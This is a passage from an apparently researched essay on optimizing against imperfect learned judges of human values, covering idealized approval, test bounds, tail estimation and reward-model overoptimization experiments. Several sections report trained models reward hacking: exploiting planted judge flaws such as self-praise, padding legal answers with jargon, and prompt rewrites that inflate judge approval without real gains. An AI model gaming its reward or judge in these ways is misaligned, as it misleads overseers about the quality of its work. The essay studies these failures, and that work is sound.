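It is unclear how often real people's idealized values would diverge this sharply. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would endorse futures that Yudkowsky describes as stripped of value, such as people living in experience machines or one optimal experience repeated endlessly. Classical and negative utilitarians are alike in many ways, but the classical ideal is a universe full of bliss, while the ideal for negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, is an empty one. But these people have not been idealized, and reflection might remove their disagreements. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient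 empirical hypothesis that no one has yet defended, though he also thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than a worthless one.

### The realist's reply

Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. Alexander concedes that his problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it; anyone else can simply do what is actually good. When two idealizations conflict, a realist can say that at least one is wrong and that there is still a fact about what is good, just as there is still a definite temperature when two thermometers give different readings.

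However, V measures approval, so a fact about goodness settles V only if good reflection leads people to recognize what is good and approve of it. Carlsmith distinguishes realists who think idealized attitudes always converge on the truth from realists who think they might not. Forethought thinks people are more likely to share moral beliefs if realism is true, but it expects the correct view to seem alien to most people, who might then refuse to learn it or act on it. A realist who doubts that idealized attitudes always converge on the truth could think that even the best possible estimate of V would be a poor guide to what is good.

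If realism is false, Forethought sees little reason to expect people's views to converge on reflection. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had. A small disagreement about this could matter enormously when deciding what to fill a galaxy with, even if it would hardly affect a choice between hospitals.

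### Agreement as a filter

An optimizer could limit itself to acting on what the procedures agree about. Coherent extrapolated volition already includes this restriction. Yudkowsky adds that when reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep those possibilities open.

In his 2004 essay, he requires more agreement for steering toward a narrow set of futures than for ruling out such a set. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, he writes, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

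A simple filter of this kind, which ranks each option by the lower of its F and L values, works very well in the bliss machine example. No machine life can then score above zero, and the best of a million options averages about 4.7 on whichever standard rates it lower. That is nearly as good as the 4.86 from optimizing for one standard alone, and it avoids the −6.2.

The filter succeeds there because plenty of excellent options satisfy both standards. Forethought warns that such options may run out. Two moral views might both prioritize curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but much later the best future by one view might exclude the best future by the other. *Position* (2026) instead looks for agreement about means. It proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules because almost any set of goals needs them. It would still require honesty even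 if idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. These requirements could exclude many bad options, but they do not rank the rest.

The filter also depends on which procedures it includes. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament of versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. It warns that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, a parliament chosen at random could be made up mostly of insane members. Developers would also have to estimate each member's verdict. If one language model supplied all the estimates, they might share mistakes, and a search for options that every member seems to approve of would favor those for which the model overestimates every member's approval.

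Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the procedures. Disagreement is more useful, since an optimizer can at least use it as a signal to stop. Yudkowsky proposes that when extrapolated wishes become too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

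## Can tests on ordinary cases show how the estimate errs at the extremes?

Assume again that V has a definite value for every option, and that a developer has tested a judge on many ordinary cases without finding a serious mistake. If a search samples from those same cases, the developer can use simple arithmetic to work out how many options it can safely consider. Any assurance about a wider search depends on assumptions about the tails that the test results cannot confirm.

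### What a clean test rules out

An error is gross if the judge overrates an option by more than some chosen amount. If a fraction p of ordinary options have gross errors, a test on m random cases includes none of them with probability (1 − p)^m. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so a test that finds no gross errors gives 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than about 3/m. For m = 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A million candidates could then include 300 gross errors, and the search goes wrong if one of them outscores everything else.

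If the estimate makes no gross errors on m test cases, a search can compare at most about m/300 candidates while keeping the chance of any gross error among them below 1%. Ten thousand clean cases therefore support only a best-of-33 search. This is a worst-case limit, since the real error rate may be far lower and some gross errors will not lift an option to the top.

Scoring an option usually takes much less work than finding out how good it is, so a developer can improve the test by choosing which cases to check. Suppose the developer scores a large pool and draws the 10,000 test cases from the top hundredth. If none has a gross error, at most 3 in a million of all options are both high-scoring and grossly overrated. The table gives the highest chance that such an option is among the candidates, given those bounds.

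| Candidates searched | 10,000 random cases clean | 10,000 cases from the top hundredth clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. Each judge's scores rank all the options, and a curve shows the average true value, V, at each rank. If two judges' curves differ only in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results differ by at most the range of V multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^n. The top ten-thousandth therefore hardly affects a best-of-100 search, but it can determine the result of a best-of-100,000 search. So for any curve and any pool size K, another curve gives almost the same results for every n up to K, but then returns V to its average as n grows. Even steady improvement up to K cannot rule out this later return to average.

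### Estimating a tail from its largest values

To say anything about wider searches, a developer has to estimate the shape of the tail and extrapolate. The simplest tool is a quantile plot, which pairs the largest observed score with the largest score expected under a reference distribution such as the normal, and so on down the ranking. The points form a straight line if the reference fits, and they bend upward at the right end if the observed tail is heavier than the reference's.

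The Hill estimator measures how heavy the tail is. It divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail that falls as 1/t^α, the result is close to 1/α, with a relative error of about 1/√k. For the Student-t judge in the earlier examples, it should be near 0.33.

The Hill estimator returns a number for any sample of positive scores, whether or not a power law fits. *SHIFT* (2026) warns against over-interpreting that number when the tail is bounded. The estimate also varies with k, the number of top scores used. Scores drawn from a normal distribution give about 0.13 from the top 1% and 0.08 from the top 0.1%. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a level stretch. There may not be one, and *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) mentions the "Hill horror plots" that result. The estimate also depends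 on where zero lies on the scale, which is arbitrary for reward models. Adding 5 to every normal score lowers the top-1% estimate from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing any option's rank.

With enough data, these tools can still detect a tail that is heavy throughout. Among 10,000 options, for example, the highest score is typically about 4.2 for the earlier normal judge and about 7 for the Student-t judge. Heavy-tailed errors that affect only one option in 100,000 are much harder to detect, since a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Gui and colleagues prove that, when V is bounded and the errors are independent of it, mixing any share of power-law errors into lighter-tailed ones eventually returns expected V to baseline; a smaller share only delays this.

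Extrapolation usually relies on extreme value theory. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves. The family's shape parameter, ξ, is positive for a power law, zero for normal or exponential tails, and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Analysts estimate ξ from the largest observations and extend the curve beyond them. This assumes that the threshold was high enough and that no different kind of option appears further out. Analysts can check the fit only up to the largest observation.

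Such forecasts can work when future cases resemble the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly divided 7,725 harmful queries, many of them paraphrases of one another, into 30% for estimation and 70% to represent deployment. Estimates from the smaller part reliably predicted how bad the worst query in the larger part would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made a similar extrapolation and expressed the hope that past queries would be representative of future ones. That hope is reasonable when many users are typing questions, but much less so when an optimizer is looking for the judge's mistakes.

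### The measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2024, on two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models 30,000 strings of random tokens to score, and gave the larger one 16,000 more strings written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the chat model's text. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate of tail heaviness was about 0.20 in one part of its plot but fluctuated elsewhere. They gave more weight to the chat model's text because it is closer to what developers would optimize, and concluded that the tails were probably light.

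Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to build high-scoring strings. The best one scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making the model produce that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, slightly more than picking the best of a million samples does, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against a heavy tail, which would allow enormous scores at a small KL divergence. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher-scoring ones that theirs missed.

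These are tails of the score U, not the error X. X can be large even when U is ordinary, as with the ruinous plan in the earlier example. The samples of random and chat-written strings are also weak evidence about the texts that a capable optimizer would construct.

Later work shows that such measurements can easily mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied a toxicity classifier to text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. In the full data, scores piling up just below the classifier's maximum of 1 inflated ξ to between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail. After a transformation that removes the ceiling, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. An apparent difference between two of the models also disappeared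 when Zhou moved the threshold slightly. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 observations above the threshold in each sample, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) computed Hill estimates separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they first rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. Their result shows that prompts differ a good deal, but it is not evidence of heavy tails in the sense used here.

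Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct measurement. If V is simply whether an answer is correct, all wrong answers have the same V, so the spread of their scores is the spread of the judge's errors on them. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model, using six recent open reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both groups are normal, the wrong answers' top score catches up when the number of candidates is roughly

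e^((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers average 1 point higher and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 270,000 candidates if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, and at about 260 if it is 1.3. A developer can easily measure that difference in an ordinary sample, but the forecast also requires both distributions to stay normal far beyond it.

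Gui and colleagues took 13 reward models and five tasks from a 2024 collection with 32 answers per prompt, and compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with the average. The top four were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on a programming task. The researchers then tested which measurements predict where a narrower search would help, using separate data to confirm the benefit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the correctness of the top answers scored 0.98, the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers scored 0.97, and the spread of the top scores scored only 0.36. There were too few confirmed cases to tell which of the best two measurements was better, but ordinary accuracy was a useful warning sign for searches of up to 32 candidates.

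### When the test has the same blind spots

Developers can check a math answer but can't observe idealized approval, so they compare the judge with a stand-in, such as a panel of experts or raters who have had longer to deliberate. If T is the stand-in's verdict, the measured error is

U − T = (U − V) − (T − V).

The test measures the difference between the judge's scores and those of the experts who stand in for idealized approval, so any error they share cancels. Suppose the judge's errors and the experts' errors each have a standard deviation of 0.48. If the errors are independent, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.68, and the judge looks less accurate than it is. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.30, and the judge looks more accurate than it is. Shared errors matter most for options such as a persuasive argument with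 a hidden flaw. If the argument persuades both the experts and the judge, the test counts the judge's approval as correct.

Giving raters more time to deliberate removes some of the errors they share, and a developer can measure how much their verdicts change as a result. If the verdicts stop changing, the raters may have reached V, or they may still be wrong and have no way left to discover it.

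The overlap is greater when language models help write the answer key. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) avoided the RewardBench 2 benchmark because some of its reference answers came from the same model families as the judges being tested. Kohli instead asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models differed from the majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so having the same kind of judge deliberate longer does not guarantee an independent check.

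The human majority can be wrong, so the models may have been right on some of those 51 items. But the models' errors were about as strongly correlated on an earlier version of RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, so mistakes by the human majority are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Does disagreement among judges reveal extreme errors?

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, which reduces the errors that the measures do not share. Kohli calculates how much independent information k judges provide when their errors have an average correlation of r:

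k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For the nine models, the correlation r was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 2.6. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families.

Suppose nine numerical judges each have a correlation of 0.9 with V, and their errors are normal and correlated with each other at 0.39. If we pick the winner from a million options by average score, that score overrates it by about 0.50, compared with 1.03 when we use a single judge. All nine judges share about 85% of the remaining error. Their disagreement doesn't reveal this shared error, because in this model the spread of the nine scores is independent of both their average and V, so the judges disagree no more about the winner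 than about an ordinary option.

Disagreement between judges is much more informative about gross errors that only one judge makes. If one judge scores an option 40 and the other eight score it near 1, the obvious response is to use the median or send the option to a person. Suppose each of two judges grossly overrates one option in 10,000. Both will overrate the same option only once in 100 million cases if their errors are independent, but this can happen as often as once in 10,000 if the errors come from the same flaw.

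When the nine models in Kohli's panel all agreed, their answer was wrong 9% of the time. When any of them disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 37% of the time. A developer who sent every disputed item to a person would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to send 681 of the 1,000 items. The other 29 errors were on unanimous items. An optimizer that keeps only options on which all the judges agree therefore avoids the errors on disputed items, but still searches among options where unanimous errors remain.

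### Capping and rescaling scores

A developer who cannot measure the tail can try to change it by rescaling the score, but this does not affect best of n. Taking logarithms, for example, can make a heavy-tailed score light-tailed. Best of n depends only on the ranking, as Gui and colleagues emphasize, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves the winner unchanged. The theorem that guarantees good results for light-tailed errors does not apply to the new score, because its errors are no longer independent of V. Rescaling matters only for methods that use the size of the score, such as training with a KL penalty.

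Capping the scores helps more. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion option that scores 100 too high, the ideal solution with β = 1 almost always produced that option. If scores are capped at 5, the option's probability can rise by a factor of at most about 150, so it remains very rare.

In best of n, picking at random among the options tied at the cap works well against errors too rare for a test to find. Suppose 10,000 random cases have shown no gross error, and the cap leaves the top hundredth of options tied. At most 3 in 10,000 options have gross errors, so even if all of them are in the tied group, they make up no more than 3% of it. When the judge is good, however, this method lowers expected V. For the normal judge with a correlation of 0.9, V averages 2.40 in the top hundredth, compared with 4.38 for the best of a million.

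A cap is less reliable against common errors. In the earlier example where one option in 100 is bad but tends to score around 3, a cap at 3 leaves a tied group that is 79% bad, with an average true value of −0.9. A cap at 2 reduces the bad share to 27% and raises the average to 1.2. A test on 10,000 random cases would contain about 100 of these bad options, enough evidence for the developer to lower the cap.

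A cap can also introduce errors when very large values are genuine, as in the earlier example of a trading system. Capping may do no harm if the score was not exactly the real goal. Kwa and colleagues mention research on Atari games, where developers routinely clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. The 3% bound also assumes that the search samples from the distribution the developer tested. An optimizer that constructs its options can build a grossly overrated one that reaches the cap, and a better option would then score no higher.

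## What happens when real learned judges are optimized against?

Researchers can optimize against a judge and measure how good the results are, rather than extrapolate from the judge's record. This requires the true value of every output, which would be slow and costly to get from people, so many of these experiments treat the scores of a second, usually larger model as the truth. True value measured this way usually improves at first and then declines while the judge's score keeps rising. With some judges, however, it had not declined by the end of the experiment.

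### A larger model in place of the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, introduced the experimental design that later studies followed. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They optimized a language model's answers against each judge, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

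The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit its change from the starting average:

best of n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and from judge to judge. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from the results of searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

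According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, a search would need about 50 billion before its choice was no better than a random one. No experiment has come near that number. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Training can cover such distances more easily because each step starts where the previous one ended.

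Judges with more parameters had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers from the start than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

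### Why independent errors do not fit

The fall in the gold score is evidence about the judges' errors. If each judge's error were independent of the gold score, the judge's scores would have a tail at least as heavy as the error's, since a huge error added to an ordinary true value gives a huge score. But the scores showed no sign of a heavy tail. At high selection strengths they grew roughly in proportion to √KL, which means a rise of about 30% between the best of 1,000 and the best of 60,000. Normally distributed scores would rise by about the same amount, while scores with the Student-t judge's power-law tail would nearly quadruple. Measurements by Kwa and colleagues on other reward models also pointed to light tails. So if the errors were independent, they would have to be light-tailed too.

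Independent, light-tailed errors would not normally make the gold score fall. If the logarithm of the error density curves downward everywhere, as it does for a normal distribution, a higher score always implies a higher expected true value, whatever the distribution of V. Since the gold score did fall, the errors most likely depend on the kind of answer. This is not a strict proof, because independent errors with an odd enough shape can also cause a temporary dip, as in the earlier example where every error was +10 or −10, but nothing suggests such a shape here.

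A gold score below its starting level is stronger evidence that the errors are not independent. As explained earlier, selecting by score cannot lower expected V if the errors are independent, however heavy their tails. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, unpenalized training left the gold score far below its starting level. However, training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the score, so the drop may have another cause.

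Gao and colleagues interpret their curves similarly, attributing part of the gap between the judge's score and the gold score to regressional Goodhart. This part appears from the start, because the constant a is smaller than the slope of the judge's own score. They expect the b term, which bends the curve downward, to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, as optimization moves the answers away from those the judge was trained on.

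If so, retraining the judge on the optimized answers should help with only the second part. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula predicts that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new judge for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. Going from three rounds to six should help as much as going from one to two. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model and found that the decline shrank from round to round. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared.

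### Other shapes of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger under best-of-n and similar methods. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. According to the paper's theorem, the curve changes direction at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

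That is too general. Let u be an option's rank by the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its true value is

V = u − 0.9u¹⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰⁰,

which always lies between 0 and 1. Since u^k averages n/(n + k) for the best of n, the expected true value is 0.42 for a random option, 0.55 for the best of 4, 0.24 for the best of 100 and 0.83 for the best of 10,000. The curve changes direction twice. For best of n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if V itself changes direction at most once as the rank increases. A developer who has watched the true value peak and begin to fall therefore can't be sure that it will keep falling, and steady improvement so far doesn't guarantee more.

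In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a judge that agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, always picking the highest-scoring answer became a noticeably poor strategy at around 50 candidates. From there on, picking an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the judge's score, did about 10% better. This rule favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always choose the top one.

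They also trained small judges on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When the gold score rose and then fell, they could find the peak and stop there. When a judge disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to use the judge to select answers. Finding the right n or λ requires a sample of true values, so the method works only if someone can measure those values for high-scoring answers.

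### How much does more data help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a developer can optimize against a judge trained on a given amount of data. In their model, the answers' true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The judge learns from M comparisons, and the optimizer may move a KL divergence of at most K from the starting distribution. They prove that the expected gain in true value is at most

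σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from K is the familiar one for normal scores. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and there is no reason to think an answer outside the comparisons is better than average. The optimizer is in effect choosing among about 2pM answers for which it has some information, so on average it can't do better than the best of that many normal draws. If every answer suits the prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Real judges can also learn from features that many answers share, which the model represents only crudely, through p.

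The theory implies that with an ideal judge the gain would level off and never fall. An ideal judge scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, which is the Bayesian correction described earlier. Allowing the optimizer more divergence then gives it more choices, so it cannot lower the expected result. Any decline after the peak must come from differences between the judge's scores and those expected values.

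A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters compared 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best of n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each judge's picks reached at any n.

These peaks rose in a nearly straight line with √(log M). For the smallest judge, this line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger judges, √(log M) was the better fit. In every case, the returns to data diminished very quickly. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced best of n with the ideal solution under a KL penalty,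 approximated on the same answers.

The fits use only the peak of each curve, so they do not show whether the gold score flattens or falls with further optimization. The theory also does not locate the turning point precisely. For a search of 8,192 answers, which has a KL divergence of about 8.0, the upper and lower bounds allow the shortage of data to stop mattering anywhere between about 1,500 and 4.5 million comparisons, even if every answer suits the prompt. The law is therefore more useful as evidence that more data helps slowly than as a guide to how far a particular judge can be trusted.

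The gold scores were also not normally distributed. For each of the four prompts examined, the tail of bad answers was longer than the tail of good ones. A judge's errors can dominate the top scores more easily when excellent answers are this scarce.

### Correct answers as the truth

The gold model's own flaws might produce a rise and fall, so it matters whether the pattern also appears with other measures of truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured truth by whether answers to grade-school math problems were correct. Accuracy under best of n rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, with several reward models as judges. Gui and colleagues similarly found that high-scoring answers were worse than average for a few combinations of judge and task.

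In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) produced a more extreme failure with 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to maximize a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words. During training, this score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

The true reward stayed roughly flat while accuracy collapsed. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so guessing and not answering both average zero. On 320 test questions, the average reward went from 0.10 to about 0.03, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7% because the model mostly stopped answering. It gave a properly formatted answer to 11% of the questions, down from 90%. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, though the 66% is based on only about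 35 answers.

Part of the collapse may come from a length limit. The model had to give its answer last and could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Because the score rewarded length beyond that limit, the responses grew until they filled the space, which may have cut off the answers. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate this effect from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer. The score was also a simple formula that ignored correctness, so the experiment illustrates how a search exploits surface features but does not test an estimate with a good record.

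### Language models as judges

Language-model judges usually start with a much better record. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known flaw at a time in such a judge. A 27-billion-parameter model graded answers against a list of criteria, and an answer received a 0.5 bonus if it contained a particular feature, such as certain words or praise of its own quality. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to maximize this score and separately tracked the grades without the bonus.

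The trained model exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight settings. The table shows its results on separate tests of instruction following and health questions.

| Training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted flaw | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | not exploited |
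| Bonus for blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

All six models that exploited a flaw did worse than the model trained without one. Four also did worse than the untrained model, which meets the test's standard for harmful optimization. The other two improved on the untrained model because the rest of the judge's score still rewarded good answers.

The model exploited a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following task, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in others, and the model was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting it only around step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with real quality. A feature that makes a judge look accurate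 on ordinary cases can therefore be the one the model exploits first, as in the earlier example of two features that usually go together.

Because the researchers chose the flaws and the size of the bonus, these results show how exploitation develops but not how often ordinary judges have such flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models could learn to exploit judges that were 93% to 99% accurate on ordinary answers, and that accuracy did not predict which judges would fail. However, only models that the researchers had deliberately primed learned to exploit the judges.

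Optimization can also change a model's instructions rather than the model itself. In Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an automatic process rewrote a system's instructions to increase a judge's approval. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set of cases that developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

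A judge can also fail because it lacks information it needs. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model that rated how human a reply sounded without being given the conversation. It performed reasonably when tested alone, but a model trained against it learned to sound natural at the expense of logical consistency. A reward model that was given the conversation led to a better balance of the two.

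### A judge of moral arguments

The experiment closest to estimating idealized approval comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the same model as the judge. They hoped that by learning to argue well, the model would also learn to judge well.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, and a logic program checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight arguments for each. It then compared every pair of the eight twice, reversing the order the second time, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred overall.

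The judge had a fairly good record. It compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose the same argument both times for about two-thirds of the pairs. Those choices matched the human preference 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people's preference was strongest.

After training, the model used "must" and "should" far more often and gave fewer reasons and concessions, which was largely the style the judge rewarded. The model also became more decisive on tests it had not trained on. In ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards.

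The model's moral judgment did not improve. On advice questions, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% compared with 45.3%). It accepted the assumptions in a question slightly more often, and a larger, unchanged model that judged the same replies confirmed the increase. On a test that asks for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.5 to 4.8 points). Two further versions of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's private reasoning, also made the model more consistent without improving its judgment.

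A developer who used consistency as a sign of sound judgment would have seen only progress. But the decline is small, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. No person rated the trained model's arguments, so they may have become better, worse or merely more forceful. The experiment also tests two assumptions at once, that the judge recognizes good arguments and that learning to argue well improves moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that one cannot tell from a judge's accuracy on human arguments what drives its preferences among the trained model's arguments.

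### How close is this to idealized approval?

A gold model can be wrong in ways that these experiments do not detect. Gao and colleagues print the answers their search chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The search chose the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 candidates, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. It chose a description of a tornado from 100 candidates, and that scored −0.34. It chose a description of a pothole from 30,000, and the gold model scored that at 0.55, so the experiment counted a wrong answer as an improvement on the correct one.

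The gold model and the judges were also all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that comparing their scores would not reveal. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using judges from a different model family, but those judges still learned to assess quality only from the gold model.

The optimization in these experiments is modest. The largest best-of-n search covered 60,000 answers, and the reinforcement learning typically ran for a few hundred steps on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. A system that could work out a judge's weaknesses and write answers that exploit them might make the judge fail much sooner than the fitted curves suggest, and in different ways.

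Finally, none of these studies measures V. At best, they measure how far a judge departs from what people currently approve of or already know to be right. Even the fable test compares the model's choice with a single reference moral that someone chose.

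## Is extreme divergence likely, or only possible?

No one has measured idealized approval under extreme optimization, so predictions about it rest on theory. Many theorems show only that harm is possible, by constructing errors that lead a search to a terrible option. To show that harm is likely, someone would also have to show that real judges tend to make such errors, or that almost any errors would have the same effect.

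### Harmful errors always exist

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that extreme divergence is possible even under a strict accuracy guarantee. Suppose a developer can guarantee that a judge's score for a randomly drawn state of the world, on a scale from 0 to 1, rarely differs from the true value by more than some tolerance. For any tolerance and failure rate, however small, some judge meets this guarantee and still gives its highest score to the worst state. Roughly, the proof starts with a perfectly accurate judge and adds a spike in its scores at the worst state. States vary continuously in this model, so the spike can be too narrow for random tests to hit, but a strong enough optimizer will still select the worst state.

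A judge can fail even when it values all the right things. In one of the paper's examples, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them differently from the owners, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown such judges to be likely, and they describe the judge with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating how likely such judges are would require a probability distribution over the judges that training might produce. Machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, so one could assign simpler judges a higher probability. But changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can make the resulting probability as large or as small as one likes.

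The outcome depends heavily on this distribution. Suppose there are a million states, the best has a true value of 0.9, and a judge is right about all but 50 chosen at random, to which it gives random scores between 0 and 1. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of those scores exceeds 0.9, in which case an optimizer that can reach any state will choose one that the judge got wrong. That state's expected true value is the average over all states, and the chance that it is the worst is only one in a million. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong about every state, but never by more than 0.05. The state it rates highest will then have a true value within 0.1 of the best state's.

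### What counts as a catastrophe

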